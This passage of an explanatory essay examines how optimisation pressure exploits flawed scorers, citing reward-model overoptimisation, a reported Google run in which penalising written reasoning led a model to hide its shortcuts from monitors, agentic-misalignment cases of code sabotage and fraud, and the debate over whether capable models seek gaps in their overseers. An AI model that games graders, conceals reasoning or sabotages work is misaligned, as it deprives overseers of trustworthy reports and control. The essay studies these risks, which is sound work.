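With the bug, comparing 1,000 designs gives a worse result than comparing 100. The bug affects one design in 1,000, so an engineer who tests the scorer on 100 random designs has a 90% chance of missing it. But among 1,000 designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets the extra points, and such a design then almost certainly wins. Among 10,000 designs, the winner practically always has them. The search has turned a rare fault into the usual outcome, much as happened with KataGo's trouble with rings, but here only the engineer was searching.

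*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a similar result about how the errors are distributed. Searching harder does little harm if the errors follow a normal distribution, but if large errors are common enough compared with large differences in quality, options near the top of the ranking get worse as their scores rise. A later formalisation, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drops the assumption that the errors are independent of quality.

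Researchers have measured the effect in language models too. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), they let one scoring model stand in for true quality and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then picked the best of *n* answers according to an imitation. If *d* measures how far this selection moves the answers from what the model would normally write, the true score changed by about

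*d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β are positive constants. The true score therefore rises at first, peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls, while the imitation's score keeps going up. The study warned that these curves might break down once models become capable of manipulating the scorer deliberately, which the models of 2022 weren't.

As with the photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues selected, the designs and answers don't depend on the scorer's faults, but which ones win does depend on them. An engineer should therefore apply the dependence test to the winners, since people will use those.

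### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Reinforcement learning puts the same pressure on a language model. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. In what researchers call reward hacking, the model gets a high score through a shortcut that doesn't accomplish the task, and training can then reinforce that shortcut.

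*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well. The run was small, and Google didn't release any model from it.

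According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. So the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, though apparently in far fewer words. Anyone who judged the training by those words would have thought the problem was going away when it was getting worse.

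Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, and there the mentions stayed roughly constant. Comparing the two runs is close to a direct application of the dependence test, and it suggests that the reasoning changed because the penalty could reach it. Nobody at Google wanted the model to hide anything, and the model didn't need to want to either. Training made whatever the penalty missed more common, as the Swedish tests did with the chlamydia they missed.

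### Will a capable system look for the gaps itself?

At Google, the training process did the searching. It is harder to say whether a trained system will itself search for flaws in its goals or in the people and programs that check its work, and researchers have disagreed about this for years.

Yudkowsky thinks developers of advanced AI need what Schneier and others call a security mindset. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) contrasts this with ordinary paranoia, using a website's passwords as an example. An ordinarily paranoid designer imagines that someone might steal the password file and guards it better, which stops the attacks the designer thought of. A designer with a security mindset stores only scrambled versions that can't easily be turned back into passwords, so the system's safety no longer depends on the assumption that nobody will steal the file.

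An AI system can fail in adversarial ways without hating anyone. In a 2016 talk, *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky compared the problem with cryptography because a powerful search can select for unusual outcomes that its designers never considered. As with the engineer's buggy scorer, if a system compares enough plans, and its goal differs from what people want in even one plan in a billion, it may well choose that plan. On this view, testing the system on ordinary tasks could miss the problem, just as testing the scorer on 100 random designs could miss the bug.

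Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, agrees with much of this. In essays from late 2022, including *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, he argues that a system built to find the plan a grader rates highest would find plans that fool the grader, and that nobody can make a grader good enough to prevent this. He concludes that developers shouldn't build such a system and don't need to.

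Turner compares a child who wants to do whatever his mother will judge to be hard work with a child who wants to work hard. The first child has a reason to find out what fools his mother. The second has no such reason, even if she is easy to fool and his own idea of hard work is a little vague. He thinks up plans because they involve working hard, rather than searching every possible plan for the one that best fits a flawed definition.

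Quintin Pope, who has worked with Turner, criticizes the comparison with computer security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). A bank can't choose who attacks it. But the developers' own training would produce the opponent that Yudkowsky worries about, so training that works would leave no opponent to defend against.

Yudkowsky often points to evolution as evidence that this is hard. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet people invented contraception. Pope answers that evolution shaped only the genes, and that people acquire most of their values from what feels rewarding during their lives. For example, people like ice cream because they have eaten and enjoyed it. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding a system for bad behaviour.

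Yudkowsky also thinks that nobody should build a system that looks for ways around its developers and then rely on containing it. The disagreement is about what ordinary training produces. Pope and Turner are right that a vague or slightly wrong goal doesn't by itself make a system look for cases where the goal is wrong. People's values are full of inconsistencies, and few people go looking for them. But people do look for loopholes in tax law when there is enough money in it, and rewarding AI systems for high scores could similarly train them to look for loopholes in the scoring.

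Google's accident also shows that avoiding rewards for bad behaviour is harder than it sounds, since a company with every reason to be careful gave them by mistake. But this is evidence about the training process, and it doesn't show that the finished model would look for new gaps if someone changed the penalty.

### Evidence from 2026

Some recent results favour Pope and Turner. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' rate of misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas in which they could misbehave themselves, a situation quite different from giving advice. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents that explain how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

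In the same experiments, training the model on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. The repairs in Go followed the same pattern, each covering little beyond the examples in it. So alignment training can carry over widely or hardly at all, depending on what the examples teach. A score near zero on a fixed test also doesn't show how the model would do against a search for the cases it handles worst.

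*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted with fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while working as agents. Case studies like these show that such failures still exist after training, but not how common they are. They also don't show a system searching for flaws in its overseers, since the researchers searched for the failures.

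Newer models may cheat less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. This is good news on either view, but it hardly helps to decide between them, because a model no longer inclined to cheat and a grader with fewer known gaps would both lower the measured rate of cheating.

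The most careful outside judgement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of advanced models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued in August that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely, partly because the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, the ability to act against their developers unnoticed. It also argued that the models were very unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment that nobody had detected.

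Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low. But they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

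The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts of it, though it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions.

METR's reasoning supports Pope and Turner less than the words "low risk" suggest. If the models are safe because they couldn't do much harm unnoticed, we can infer little from their safety about whether they would look for gaps if they were more capable. Their safety doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's view either, because a weak system that searches badly can look like one that never searches.

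An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities also has to be made again for each new model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research, which is a separate danger from misalignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its misalignment argument that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

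An experiment could distinguish the two views better than counting more failures. Suppose developers train a model with a grader that overlooks mistakes in spreadsheets, and the finished model makes careless mistakes in 6% of its spreadsheets and 1% of its charts. The developers then freeze the model's weights and have a second grader check its work. This grader checks spreadsheets well but overlooks mistakes in charts, and the model can find out how it works.

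If the careless mistakes stay in the spreadsheets, they are habits left over from training, as Pope and Turner would expect, and developers could hope to remove them with better examples. If the mistakes move to the charts, the model is responding to the new grader's weak point, which is what Yudkowsky fears. The trend across models would be even more informative, because Yudkowsky's argument implies that the shift should grow as models become more capable, including in models that did well on ordinary alignment tests. If much stronger models showed no shift, even when researchers searched hard for one, that would be good evidence for Pope and Turner.
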